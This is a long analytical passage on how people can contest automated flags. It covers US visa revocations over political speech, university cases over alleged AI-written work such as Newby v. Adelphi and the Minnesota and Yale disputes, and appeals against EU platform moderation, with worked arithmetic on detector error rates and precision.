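The agency can easily show a speaker which words raised a content classifier's score by deleting one phrase at a time and scoring the rest again. Suppose the message "You'll get what's coming on Friday" scores 0.94, but only 0.35 without "on Friday". The sender then knows he has to explain the date, and can reply that Friday is the day of the recall election. A provenance detector's score is harder to explain this way because it usually depends on small signs spread across the whole text.

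The right applies to automated decisions, so an agency may owe less of an explanation if its staff actually review each flag. National laws can also restrict the right for reasons of public security, and separate rules cover the police.

### How officials picked people for "Catch and Revoke"

The US programme for revoking visas over speech offers almost none of these protections. In January 2025, President Trump signed two executive orders, one on foreign terrorists and one on antisemitism. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable called "Catch and Revoke" a few weeks later. It told consular officers to monitor visa holders through the government's law enforcement systems and generally to revoke the visas of those caught misusing them. By December, the government had reportedly revoked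 the visas or ended the student status of more than 8,000 foreign students. Most of these cases were probably not about speech. In August, when the total was about 6,000, State Department officials told reporters that 200 to 300 involved support for terrorism.

The best evidence of how officials picked speakers comes from a July 2025 trial in Boston, in a suit by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association. In *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, Judge Young (2025) traces each case through several offices. Analysts at Homeland Security Investigations, part of the immigration enforcement agency ICE, wrote a report on a person. Andre Watson, a senior ICE official, could then send a letter to the State Department. John Armstrong, the department's top consular official, handled visa revocations and made recommendations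 to Secretary of State Rubio on green-card holders and foreign policy cases.

The analysts worked through about 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews, according to the trial findings summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026). Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office, testified that his staff used such lists without firmly understanding how people came to be on them, according to a Common Dreams report citing The New York Times. He also said that his staff independently verified the information before it went into a report, according to JTA's *Deportation filing confirms that Trump officials used Canary Mission list* (2025).

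Verifying that a student went to a protest can't confirm that the student supported terrorism unless somebody has defined support, and Hatch received no definition. Armstrong had no guidance on what counts as antisemitism, though his department's website says that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of other countries isn't antisemitic. Without a definition, nobody can count the programme's mistakes or calculate its precision for the *Mathews* test.

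The reviews were also weaker than the low reporting rate implies. Analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names, but Hatch understood that the reports were to cover only people engaged in protests, because the list was too long for the usual report on everyone. Watson admitted that he had never declined to refer a case to the State Department, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AAUP v. Rubio Daily Trial Updates*. He sent the letter about Mahmoud Khalil, a leader of the protests at Columbia University, one day before agents arrested him.

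Armstrong defended the work by describing what could happen if a threat were missed, and named the Boston Marathon bombing and 9/11. The risk of such attacks is a strong reason to investigate quickly when there are signs of violence. But officials repeatedly acknowledged that the reports on the arrested students did not rely on violence or material support for terrorists. The reports cited protests, associations, posts and opinion articles.

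### What is alleged about AI, and what is shown

In March 2025, Axios, citing unnamed State Department officials, reported that AI would help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The AAUP plaintiffs argued that the programme used AI to flag speech critical of Israel, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025). Three labour unions, represented by the digital rights group EFF, made a broader claim in a suit against the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Their current complaint, EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), alleges that a vast surveillance apparatus uses AI to search foreigners' posts for views the government dislikes. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations about AI are true.

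The government has confirmed that it checks social media, but not that AI makes any decisions. In March 2025 Rubio ordered mandatory social media checks of some student visa applicants. The immigration benefits agency, USCIS, reported 12,502 individual checks in fiscal year 2025, a figure that doesn't show whether staff or software picked out the posts. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* reports that ICE also gave the software company Palantir $30 million to build a platform called ImmigrationOS, but the contract alone doesn't show that the platform flags speech.

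The trial evidence shows that officials could find most of the protesters without a detector because a website had already listed them. The trial record covers only about 200 reports, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark Trial Ends with Court's Ruling to Come*, so software could have played a larger part elsewhere. If it did, its precision was probably low, since few accounts belong to real supporters of terrorism.

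A website's list creates much the same problem for the student as a detector. Strangers categorize the student by a method that officials don't understand, and the officials treat the label as a reason to investigate. A good notice would therefore name the website as well as any software.

### The unions' lawsuit

The unions' suit could produce evidence about AI, but the government moved to dismiss it. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York argued that the unions couldn't sue because they hadn't shown that any particular member was under surveillance or faced an imminent threat. It also argued that immigration law sends all deportation-related challenges to the immigration courts first. Finally, it pointed out that Rubio's cable of 25 March 2025 allows a revocation only on "particularized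 information" that a person is ineligible, not on mere suspicion.

The rule in the cable would be a good one if officers followed it, and it could even bar them from acting on a flag alone. But the visa holder cannot enforce it and never sees the information.

The unions replied in EFF's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that they were challenging surveillance, which comes before any deportation. They cited a 1999 Supreme Court decision that lists surveilling a suspect among the decisions that one immigration law does not shield from judicial review. In May, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York disputed in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the government surveils every foreigner in the country, but it offered no evidence of its own at that stage.

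Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the government's motion on 1 October 2026. He held that the unions could sue for themselves and their members, and that he had the power to hear the case. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, he ordered the government to answer the complaint by 16 October and called the parties to a conference on 21 October. The answer must respond to each allegation, including those about AI. If the case continues, the unions can then demand documents about the tools.

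### Rulings on the policy

Judge Young ruled for the AAUP on 30 September 2025. He found by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require, that the secretaries of state and homeland security had acted together to chill the speech of foreign students and academics. In January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also created a quick way for the associations' members to challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court has suspended that remedy, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. The government's appeal is fully briefed but has no hearing date yet.

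Young declined to issue an injunction, an order that would forbid the government to continue the policy. The plaintiffs want one because officials still deny that the policy exists and say they may use the same legal powers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy*.

In August 2026, the federal court in northern California ruled for Stanford University's student newspaper and an unnamed foreign student. It held that the laws on visa revocation and on deportation for foreign policy reasons violate the First and Fifth Amendments when officials use them against protected speech. To rely on that ruling, a speaker has to know that officials acted because of speech, and a revocation notice may not give a reason.

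### Why one visa holder can rarely sue

Krunal and Tejal Patel, Canadian investors in Tennessee, learned by email in March 2026 that the State Department had revoked their visas. The notices said only that "information has come to light indicating that you may be inadmissible". The Patels believe the cause was a criminal database match for selling alcohol to a minor in 2022, which Krunal had disclosed when he applied. Tejal was travelling abroad with their two children, so her visa ended at once. Krunal's will end if he leaves the country.

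*Patel v. Rubio* (LAW.co, 2026) did not involve speech, but the same law governs the revocation of a student's visa over a flagged post. Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed the suit, including the due process claim. The statute allows the secretary of state to revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion", and bars court review except in deportation proceedings where the revocation is the only ground. The Patels argued that nobody had exercised discretion, since a database match had triggered everything. Friedrich answered that the statute requires no particular process of review. On that reading, an official could revoke a visa on a flag alone, and the holder couldn't challenge it in court unless the government tried to deport them solely because of the revocation.

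Even without the statute, a due process claim would be difficult, because courts have generally held that a visa is not a liberty or property interest. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an American citizen had no constitutional liberty interest in her husband's admission to the country, after a consular officer had refused his visa, giving only a citation to the law as the reason.

Friedrich distinguished the Patels' case from suits by organisations that challenge a policy without asking for any particular visa to be restored. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had allowed one such suit in July, in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). The route to court therefore depends on who sues and what they ask for.

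| Who sues | What they want | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A visa holder who isn't in deportation proceedings | Their own visa back | No court review, under *Patel* |
| A visa holder in proceedings where the revocation is the only ground | To stop the deportation | Review is possible, but only once the government has started the case |
| A detained student | Release | The Second Circuit allows it; the Third Circuit makes such claims wait for a deportation order |
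| An organisation with foreign members | An end to the policy | Trial judges in Boston, New York and Washington have allowed it |

Organisations can win a ruling that applies to everyone, but the ruling doesn't restore anyone's visa. Organisations also need members willing to describe, at least anonymously, what they have stopped saying.

Rümeysa Öztürk's case shows that a hearing can end deportation proceedings but come too late to prevent detention. She was a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion article criticising how the university had handled student resolutions on Gaza. The State Department revoked her visa, and agents arrested her before anyone had asked her about the article. An immigration judge later ended the proceedings because the government hadn't proved that it could deport her, but by then she had spent about six weeks in detention. The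 government could easily have sent her a letter quoting the article and asking for a reply first, since she was hardly a danger and the article was already public.

The same government backed down quickly when courts could review its decision. In spring 2025, ICE terminated thousands of students' records in the database that tracks their legal status. The students filed dozens of lawsuits, and the government restored the records in late April but said it was not restoring any revoked visas.

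The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require officials to make specific findings before they revoke a visa, or allow courts to review more visa decisions. Bills in earlier Congresses would have created a board of visa appeals. Requiring findings would be the smaller change, and it would at least force an official to write down the post, rule and source that led to the decision.

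## How contested flags fare at universities

Unlike most people whose visas are revoked, students accused of using AI usually get a chance to answer before they are punished. Most of these disputes end inside the university, but some reach court, where the records show the flag, the other evidence and the procedure followed. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) lists six such lawsuits in the United States, of which a student won one, schools won two and three are still pending. The list is more useful than GradPilot's commentary, because the company sells essay help and has its own AI check.

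### A finding annulled in New York

In November 2024, Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, handed in an essay on Christianity and Islam. A tutor from the university's support programme for autistic students had helped him. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero and reported Newby for using AI, because Turnitin had scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI but, according to Oelze's report, said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant.

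Newby replied the same day with results from two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, which gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. Two weeks later Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer, told him that his professor had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for classes. Oelze wrote to Newby that he had expected Lacombe's office to make its own decision, but "it seems like their system defaults you as responsible" unless the student objects again. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who turned him down two days later.

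Adelphi University required Orion Newby, a student accused of AI plagiarism, to attend a workshop, and a second offence could have meant expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. Newby sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging the decisions of official bodies and some private ones. Because Adelphi is private, the judge could consider only whether it had acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. In January 2026, the judge annulled the finding against Newby and ordered the university to clear his record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*).

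She gave four reasons. Oelze's email undermined his own accusation. Adelphi had not let Newby bring an adviser, although its code of conduct promised one. Lacombe had not considered the two contrary detector results. And the person who issued the decision had also decided the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

The first reason is the most debatable, since Oelze complains about the procedure in his email and never says that he had changed his mind about the essay. The other three would apply to any accusation. Marber did not decide whether Newby had used AI, although CBS News reported that the court found he had not. She also did not grant his request for a tuition refund.

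Nor did she say how much the two clean results were worth. A clean result multiplies the odds that AI wrote a text by

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

If a detector catches half of all AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a clean result only halves the odds that a text is AI-written. If it catches 98%, a clean result divides those odds by about 50. The strength of Newby's evidence therefore depended on the detectors his parents picked, and nobody at Adelphi tried to find out how good they were. An accused student can also try ten detectors and submit only the two most favorable results, and a suspicious professor can submit only the two least favorable. Each side should list every detector it ran.

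### An expulsion upheld in Minnesota

In August 2024, Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, a public university, took an eight-hour exam whose instructions banned AI tools. Four graders suspected that he had used one. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), they thought his answers were unlike his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. They also put the questions to ChatGPT and found near-identical examples and phrasing, with exact matches in several places. The file also contained an AI-probability score. Yang objected to it, and the hearing panel did not rely on detector evidence, according to Brown's *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (2026).

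The university let the student choose between accepting expulsion informally and going to a hearing. He had already submitted a 35-page defence, and he chose the hearing. An advocate represented him, and he could question witnesses and present exhibits. A panel of five staff and students voted unanimously against him, and a vice provost rejected his appeal in January 2025. The expulsion also ended his student immigration status and his right to stay in the country.

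In October 2025 a federal court held that Yang had received due process through detailed notice, an advocate, a hearing and an appeal. It also found his procedural claims premature because he had not finished pursuing his remedies in the state courts. The court permanently dismissed his separate claim that the decision to expel him was irrational, according to Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student’s AI Cheating Case* (2025). The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026.

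Parts of the procedure still look unfair. Yang said he received the link to some of the ChatGPT evidence only at the end of the hearing. The appeal court replied that he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months. When his advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, the chair stopped it because the committee "does not create new evidence". The graders had generated theirs beforehand, so only one side was able to present such answers. A university could avoid this by giving the student its prompts and outputs weeks before the hearing.

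The panel also trusted the graders to recognise AI writing. The graders were therefore acting as detectors, and nobody had measured their false positive rate. The panel's other evidence was better because an outsider can check it. Yang had cited irrelevant sources, left out citations and changed his explanations. I would put more weight on the citation problems than on the changed explanations, because frightened people can contradict themselves.

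Yang also filed a privacy complaint, alleging that staff had unlawfully passed his data to ChatGPT and an outside detector. Administrative law judge McKenzie (2025) rejected it in *Order of Dismissal* because Yang had cited no law barring the university from using AI software to investigate cheating, and because the exam answers in his exhibits did not identify him.

### A suspension at Yale over a missing file

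Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur who is not a native English speaker, took the final exam in a Yale executive MBA course in spring 2024. Students had four hours and could use books but not the internet or AI. A teaching assistant noticed that Rignol's answers were 30 pages long, when almost everyone else's were under 20. A professor then ran them through GPTZero, which rated several as likely AI-written. The professor also found that at least one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answer to a simple prompt.

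eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) adds two more grounds for suspicion. Rignol did relatively poorly on the question where AI tools help least, and the teaching team doubted that anyone could write so much polished text in four hours, though they never tested this. The length was at least a reason that did not come from a detector. But one exam in 72 has to be the longest, and Rignol's was also among the highest scoring, as a strong student's might be. The weak answer is more telling, if classmates who were good at the other questions did well on that one. The staff could have checked.

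On 30 July and several times in August, Yale asked Rignol for the Word version of his exam, but he did not send one. At his hearing in November he explained that he had written the exam in Apple Pages, so there was no Word file, and he sent the Pages file an hour later. The committee wanted him to return with his laptop the same day, but he proposed the following week. That evening it suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI. After he appealed, a deputy dean asked the committee to decide that too. It found that he had used AI, citing the similarity to ChatGPT's answers, and gave him an F, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* (2025).

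Rignol sued in February 2025. He alleges discrimination based on national origin, says that Yale's own policies prohibit tools like GPTZero, and claims that officials pressed him to confess, with one hinting at deportation. He also argues that GPTZero is biased against non-native writers, but the evidence for this is much stronger for the detectors of 2023 than for current ones. To show that the detector is unreliable, he ran writing by Yale's president through it, but one bad result shows only that a detector can be wrong.

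No judge has decided the Yale MBA student's lawsuit over his discipline. In May 2025 Judge Sarah Russell refused to reinstate him while the case continues, because he had not shown harm that money couldn't repair later. Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline* (2025) quotes her reasoning. She also refused to let him sue anonymously. Keller (2025), in *Yale Can Examine Student's Electronics In AI Cheating Probe*, reports that the court allowed Yale to examine his laptop and other devices, which he had not let it do in November. By August 2026 the case had 13 claims and 125 docket entries, and no trial was near.

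### Decisions in Europe and Dubai

The Technical University of Munich rejected an applicant to a master's programme because it believed AI had written much of his admission essay. Software had given the essay an AI score of 45%. In November 2023 the Munich administrative court refused to order the university to admit him. It relied mainly on the examiners, who had compared the essay with those of other applicants and with one he had submitted the year before. Under the German rule of prima facie proof, if the facts fit a typical pattern of cheating, the student has to show that something else could plausibly explain them. This rule favours universities more than the US Supreme Court's approach to speech in *Speiser* would.

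A court in Dubai upheld a dismissal where references were fabricated. Such cases are the easiest to decide fairly because anyone can search for the source, and inventing one is usually misconduct whether a chatbot or the student did it. The university therefore does not need to establish whether AI was used.

In England and Wales, students who have used up their university's appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA). By law the OIA can't overrule academic judgement, such as what mark an essay deserves, but it can decide whether a university followed its procedures, treated the student fairly and reached a reasonable decision on the evidence. Its guidance accepts that deciding whether work is plagiarised usually involves academic judgement, but says that the judgement must rest on evidence, so a lecturer who merely repeats a detector's score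 is not exercising it.

### Why procedure decided the cases

According to GradPilot, students who win American cases do so on due process, and no court has yet ruled the detectors themselves invalid. The second claim is true, but the first rests on a single win. Procedure mattered so much partly because judges can answer the questions they ask in these cases without an opinion on Turnitin's error rate. Marber asked whether Adelphi had a rational basis for its decision and had followed its rules, and the Minnesota judges asked whether the university had substantial evidence and a fair process.

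Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) offers another explanation of why Newby won even though American courts rarely overturn academic decisions. The dispute was about what had happened rather than what counts as a violation. Judges settle factual disputes every day, whereas they know little about academic matters such as how historians cite sources.

The two decided university cases differ in corroborating evidence as clearly as in procedure. Adelphi had a Turnitin score and a professor's email that cast doubt on it. Minnesota also had the matching passages, the odd sources and the changing explanations, and its panel could drop the detector evidence without weakening its case. If Adelphi had provided an adviser and a separate appeal officer, it might well have won in court, even though the score was its only evidence against Newby.

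### Why a flag gives no source to check

Universities were used to plagiarism software long before ChatGPT, and Turnitin makes both plagiarism checkers and AI detectors. A plagiarism match shows the student's passage next to the page it resembles. If the match is a properly quoted line or a stock phrase, the lecturer can quickly see that and drop it, so a high rate of wrong matches does little harm. An AI flag comes with no source to compare. If a chatbot did write the passage, the only other copy is in a chat log that the university can't see.

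Graders try to recreate the suspected source by giving ChatGPT the exam question, as they did at Minnesota and Yale. A long, exact match is hard to explain innocently. Looser similarity is much weaker evidence, because ChatGPT and a well-prepared student draw on the same textbooks. ChatGPT also gives a different answer each time, so a grader who keeps asking will get closer to the student's text. Graders can account for this by making the same comparison with the answers of classmates nobody suspects, or with exams from before ChatGPT, and counting how often those match just as closely.

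A student suing the University of Michigan as Jane Doe describes a worse version of this method. She says her instructor gave her outline to an AI and treated the resemblance between its essay and hers as proof that she had used AI. Two essays written from the same outline will resemble each other regardless of who wrote them. Her case does not involve a commercial detector. She has anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and argues that her instructor mistook her formal, meticulous style for a machine's. The court denied her an injunction in May 2026, and the university's motion to dismiss is pending.

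### What an innocent writer can offer

William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, cleared himself in 2023 after GPTZero flagged his work. He presented his Google Docs edit history and showed that GPTZero also flagged the Declaration of Independence and the Bible. The second point is weaker than it looks because those texts appear so often in training data that language models can predict every word, which is not true of a student's essay.

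Revision history can also count against a student. In *Harris v. Hingham*, a Massachusetts school punished a pupil over a history project after Turnitin flagged parts of it. His teacher checked the revision history and found that he had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The text also cited books that do not exist. His parents asked a federal court to raise his grade and remove the detention from his record. In November 2024 the judge refused, finding that the school had "reasonably concluded" that he broke the rules.

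| Evidence | What an honest writer can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Hours of typing, deletions and second thoughts | A paste from a notes app looks like a paste from a chatbot, and a cheat can retype a chatbot's text |
| Notes and marked-up sources | Where each idea came from | Someone can make them afterwards |
| Earlier writing | The same habits and mistakes | People improve, and tutors and editors change their style |
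| A tutor or study partner | That somebody saw the drafts | They may have seen only part of the work, or want to help |
| Oral examination | Why the writer chose this source or cut that argument | Nerves, disability or weak spoken English can look like ignorance |

A missing edit history is much weaker evidence of cheating than a convincing one is of honest work. Suppose 60% of honest students can produce a convincing history, while the rest wrote offline or in a program that kept none, and 10% of cheats can fake one. Producing a history then divides the odds of cheating by six, while failing to produce one multiplies them by only 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. In the earlier example, half the flags on non-native speakers were right. For a flagged student in that group, the probability of cheating falls from 50% to 14% with a convincing history and rises to 69% without one. The higher figure is enough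 for a finding on the "more likely than not" standard that universities commonly use, even though the only evidence is a flag and a missing file. A panel should find out what software the student used before it draws any conclusion.

An oral examination works best within days, before the student forgets the details, and with an examiner who hasn't seen the score. The student should be able to reread the essay first. Many people struggle to explain their own footnotes, so asking a few unflagged students the same questions would show how well honest writers do. For an autistic student like Newby, written questions or a familiar adviser in the room may make the test fairer.

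An oral examination tests whether the student understands the work, so its value as evidence also depends on the rule at issue. A student who wrote a draft and had a chatbot polish every sentence will probably pass, even if the polishing broke a total ban on AI. A student who carefully studied an essay written by a chatbot may pass too.

Having a student rewrite the work by hand under supervision seems to settle a disputed flag, but a school can undo this by running the rewrite through the detector it is meant to test. In a May 2026 lawsuit, Takashi Kato says that Turnitin scored his son's essay on *The Crucible* as 76% AI, and that administrators at the Palo Alto school then ran the boy's handwritten rewrite through Turnitin as well. He also alleges that the software flagged boys in the class far more often than girls. The court has not ruled on his claims.

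### Universities that dropped detectors

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022 and calculated that, at the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Vanderbilt also complained that Turnitin did not explain how the detector worked.

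Vanderbilt's figure of 750 counts wrong flags but doesn't show what share of all flags would be wrong. If AI had written a tenth of the papers and the detector caught 85% of those, it would have made 6,375 right flags and 675 wrong ones, for a precision of about 90%. A defender of detectors could fairly say that this is better than most tip-offs. But 675 is a lot of honest papers to investigate, and a lecturer with one flagged essay has no way to tell whether the flag is right. Both counts of wrong flags also assume that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written papers. At the lower rates that Jabarian and Imas measured for the best detector, Vanderbilt would have had a few dozen wrong flags at most. The objection based on the number of wrong flags has therefore weakened since 2023, but the objection that a flag can't be checked has not.

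The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. The university disputed the totals. It also said that it dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI score was the only evidence, and it stopped using the tool in March 2025. A nursing student told the broadcaster that she took six months to clear her name, and that during that time her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she applied for jobs. Another Australian university, Curtin, switched off Turnitin's AI detector from January 2026.

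GradPilot reports that the University of Waterloo in Canada, Michigan State and Yale have disabled or downgraded AI detection, often because of false positives and possible bias against non-native writers. Under Michigan State's guidance, detector outputs are "potential indicators" and should never be the sole basis for a finding. At the University at Buffalo, more than 1,100 people signed a petition to disable Turnitin's detector after it wrongly flagged a graduate student.

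Accusations continue after a university switches off its detector, because lecturers still read essays and form suspicions. Yang's panel and Doe's instructor relied on human judgement, and neither university could say how often such judgement is wrong. A university that drops a detector with a known error rate of 1% and lets each lecturer go by instinct may accuse more honest students. It is safer to change the assessment itself, with more supervised exams and more marks for explaining the work aloud.

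### Where the comparison with state measures fails

Adelphi and Yale are private, so constitutional due process did not bind them. Their students had to rely on contract, the university's published rules and laws such as Article 78. That can work well for students, and Newby won partly because Adelphi had promised every student an adviser. But a private university can promise less, and Rignol's suspension shows how broad its rules can be. A state agency that punished a speaker for being slow to hand over drafts would come close to doing what the Supreme Court forbade in *Speiser*.

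Students have also agreed, as a condition of enrolling, to submit only their own work, so in an exam that bans AI, proving that AI wrote the answer proves the offence. People who post about a mayor have made no such agreement. Judges defer to universities because universities exist to answer questions like whether a doctoral student's exam is honest work, whereas *Freedman* rests on the assumption that officials who judge speech will be too quick to suppress it.

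A university knows who claims to have written an essay, so it can call the student in, look at their earlier essays and ask for the file. A government agency looking at an anonymous post can do none of this without unmasking the speaker, which is itself a serious measure.

A university that acts on a flag alone will also usually be right much more often than a police force that does the same, because AI-written essays are far more common on campus than threats are among public posts.

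The stakes are usually lower at universities, where a flag may lead to a workshop or a failed course rather than an arrest. Yang's case is the exception, because he also lost his immigration status as a result of the university's decision. He had notice, an advocate, a hearing and an appeal before that happened. Öztürk, the Tufts student, had none of these before her arrest.

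## What appeals on online platforms show about wrongful removals

Online platforms hear millions of appeals against flags, compared with dozens at universities. Social media companies run content classifiers on much of what their users post, and EU law requires them to publish some of the results. Due process doesn't bind a platform that removes a post under its own rules, because the removal isn't a state measure. But platforms' figures are the largest record of what happens when speakers contest a flag, and platforms pass some of their flags on to the police.

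### The procedure under the Digital Services Act

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (DSA; European Parliament and Council, 2022) requires a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must explain what the restriction is, which facts and which law or platform rule it is based on, whether software found the post or made the decision, and how to object. The platform doesn't have to disclose the detector's score, threshold or error rate, so the user learns that a detector was involved but not how reliable it is.

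The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars the platform from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The original removal can be fully automatic, so the law guarantees human involvement only to people who complain. Even then, staff may be able to supervise a decision without reading the post.

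A user who loses an appeal to the platform can go to court or to an out-of-court settlement body, a private organisation that a national regulator has certified. According to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026), eleven such bodies take cases, all are currently free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. The bodies' decisions don't bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. The smallest companies are exempt from the rules on complaints and settlement.

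In October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found provisionally that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had made it too difficult to report illegal content and challenge removals. On 30 November 2026 the Commission announced that Meta's promises to fix this were now binding and that the company had four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 they needed before.

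### What platforms report about their errors

Eight large platforms sent the EU's public database 630 million statements of reasons for the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared these with the companies' own reports, which must now state how well their automated moderation works, including its recall, or detection rate.

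| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is the least useful measure. YouTube reports that its software missed nearly every violation in users' posts but was still right 99% of the time, because almost all posts are harmless. Precision is more useful to a speaker, but each company measured it by its own method, and X's near-perfect figures come from X judging its own decisions.

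The companies also contradict themselves. X told the database that it made nearly all its decisions without automation and on the day users posted the content, a claim Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their statements of reasons as fully automated. YouTube reported about 30 million removals of users' content on its own initiative but sent the database statements for 170,000. A user who relies on a statement of reasons to learn whether a machine made the decision may therefore get the wrong answer.

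TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software took down 94.1% of them with no human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that 97.6% of automated decisions in the previous six months were "confirmed as correct". If that rate still held, about 2.3 million of the automated removals in early 2026 were wrong. It is unclear from the quoted sentence who confirmed the decisions. If TikTok counted every decision as correct unless someone successfully appealed it, the true number of mistakes would be higher.

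Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a broader estimate, that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. That makes roughly one removal in ten a mistake. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure is much lower because it counts the same mistakes as a share of all posts rather than of removals. Users posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

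Error rates can also change suddenly. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in the following quarter more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period. An agency that tested its detector in spring would miss a bug introduced in autumn unless it kept sampling.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. Fifty people appeal and 30 win. The platform can truthfully report that 60% of appeals succeed, or that it reversed 3% of its removals, but its real error rate is 20%.

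If only 40 of the 1,000 removals were wrong, the same 50 people could still appeal and the same 30 could win, leaving both published figures unchanged. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the appeals show only that 30 removals were wrong and 20 were right. The other 950 were never reviewed, so the error rate could be anything from 3% to 98%. To narrow that range, the platform has to recheck a random sample of all its removals, including those nobody contested. A sample of 400 would estimate a 20% error rate to within about four percentage points.

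The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. This total of close to 50 million reversals is a minimum, since it leaves out everyone who gave up. The 30% rate covers only appealed decisions, so it does not show what share of all removals were wrong. For the blogging site Tumblr, Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* gives an approval rate of 42% for users' appeals, or 47% after excluding the 10% of appeals that were duplicates.

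YouTube's copyright system, which matches uploads against files that rights holders supply, shows how rarely people appeal. YouTube's first report on the system covers the first half of 2021, when the system made about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes. Neither percentage shows how often the system errs, because we don't know how many of the 718 million undisputed claims were wrong.

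### Decisions by settlement bodies

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute settlement body in Dublin, publishes the most detailed figures. It judges whether a platform followed its own rules, so its decisions are not findings about the law. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions. After looking at the content, the centre overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193, an overturn rate of 59%. In the other 7,378 cases the platform never handed over the content, so the centre found for the user by default without reviewing it. Counting those cases as overturned would raise the rate to 88%.

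The rate also combines different kinds of complaints. Most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a platform to take down someone else's post. The centre overturned 52% of the nearly 600 decisions in which a platform had removed the user's own content.

| Rule the platform applied when it removed the post | Reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
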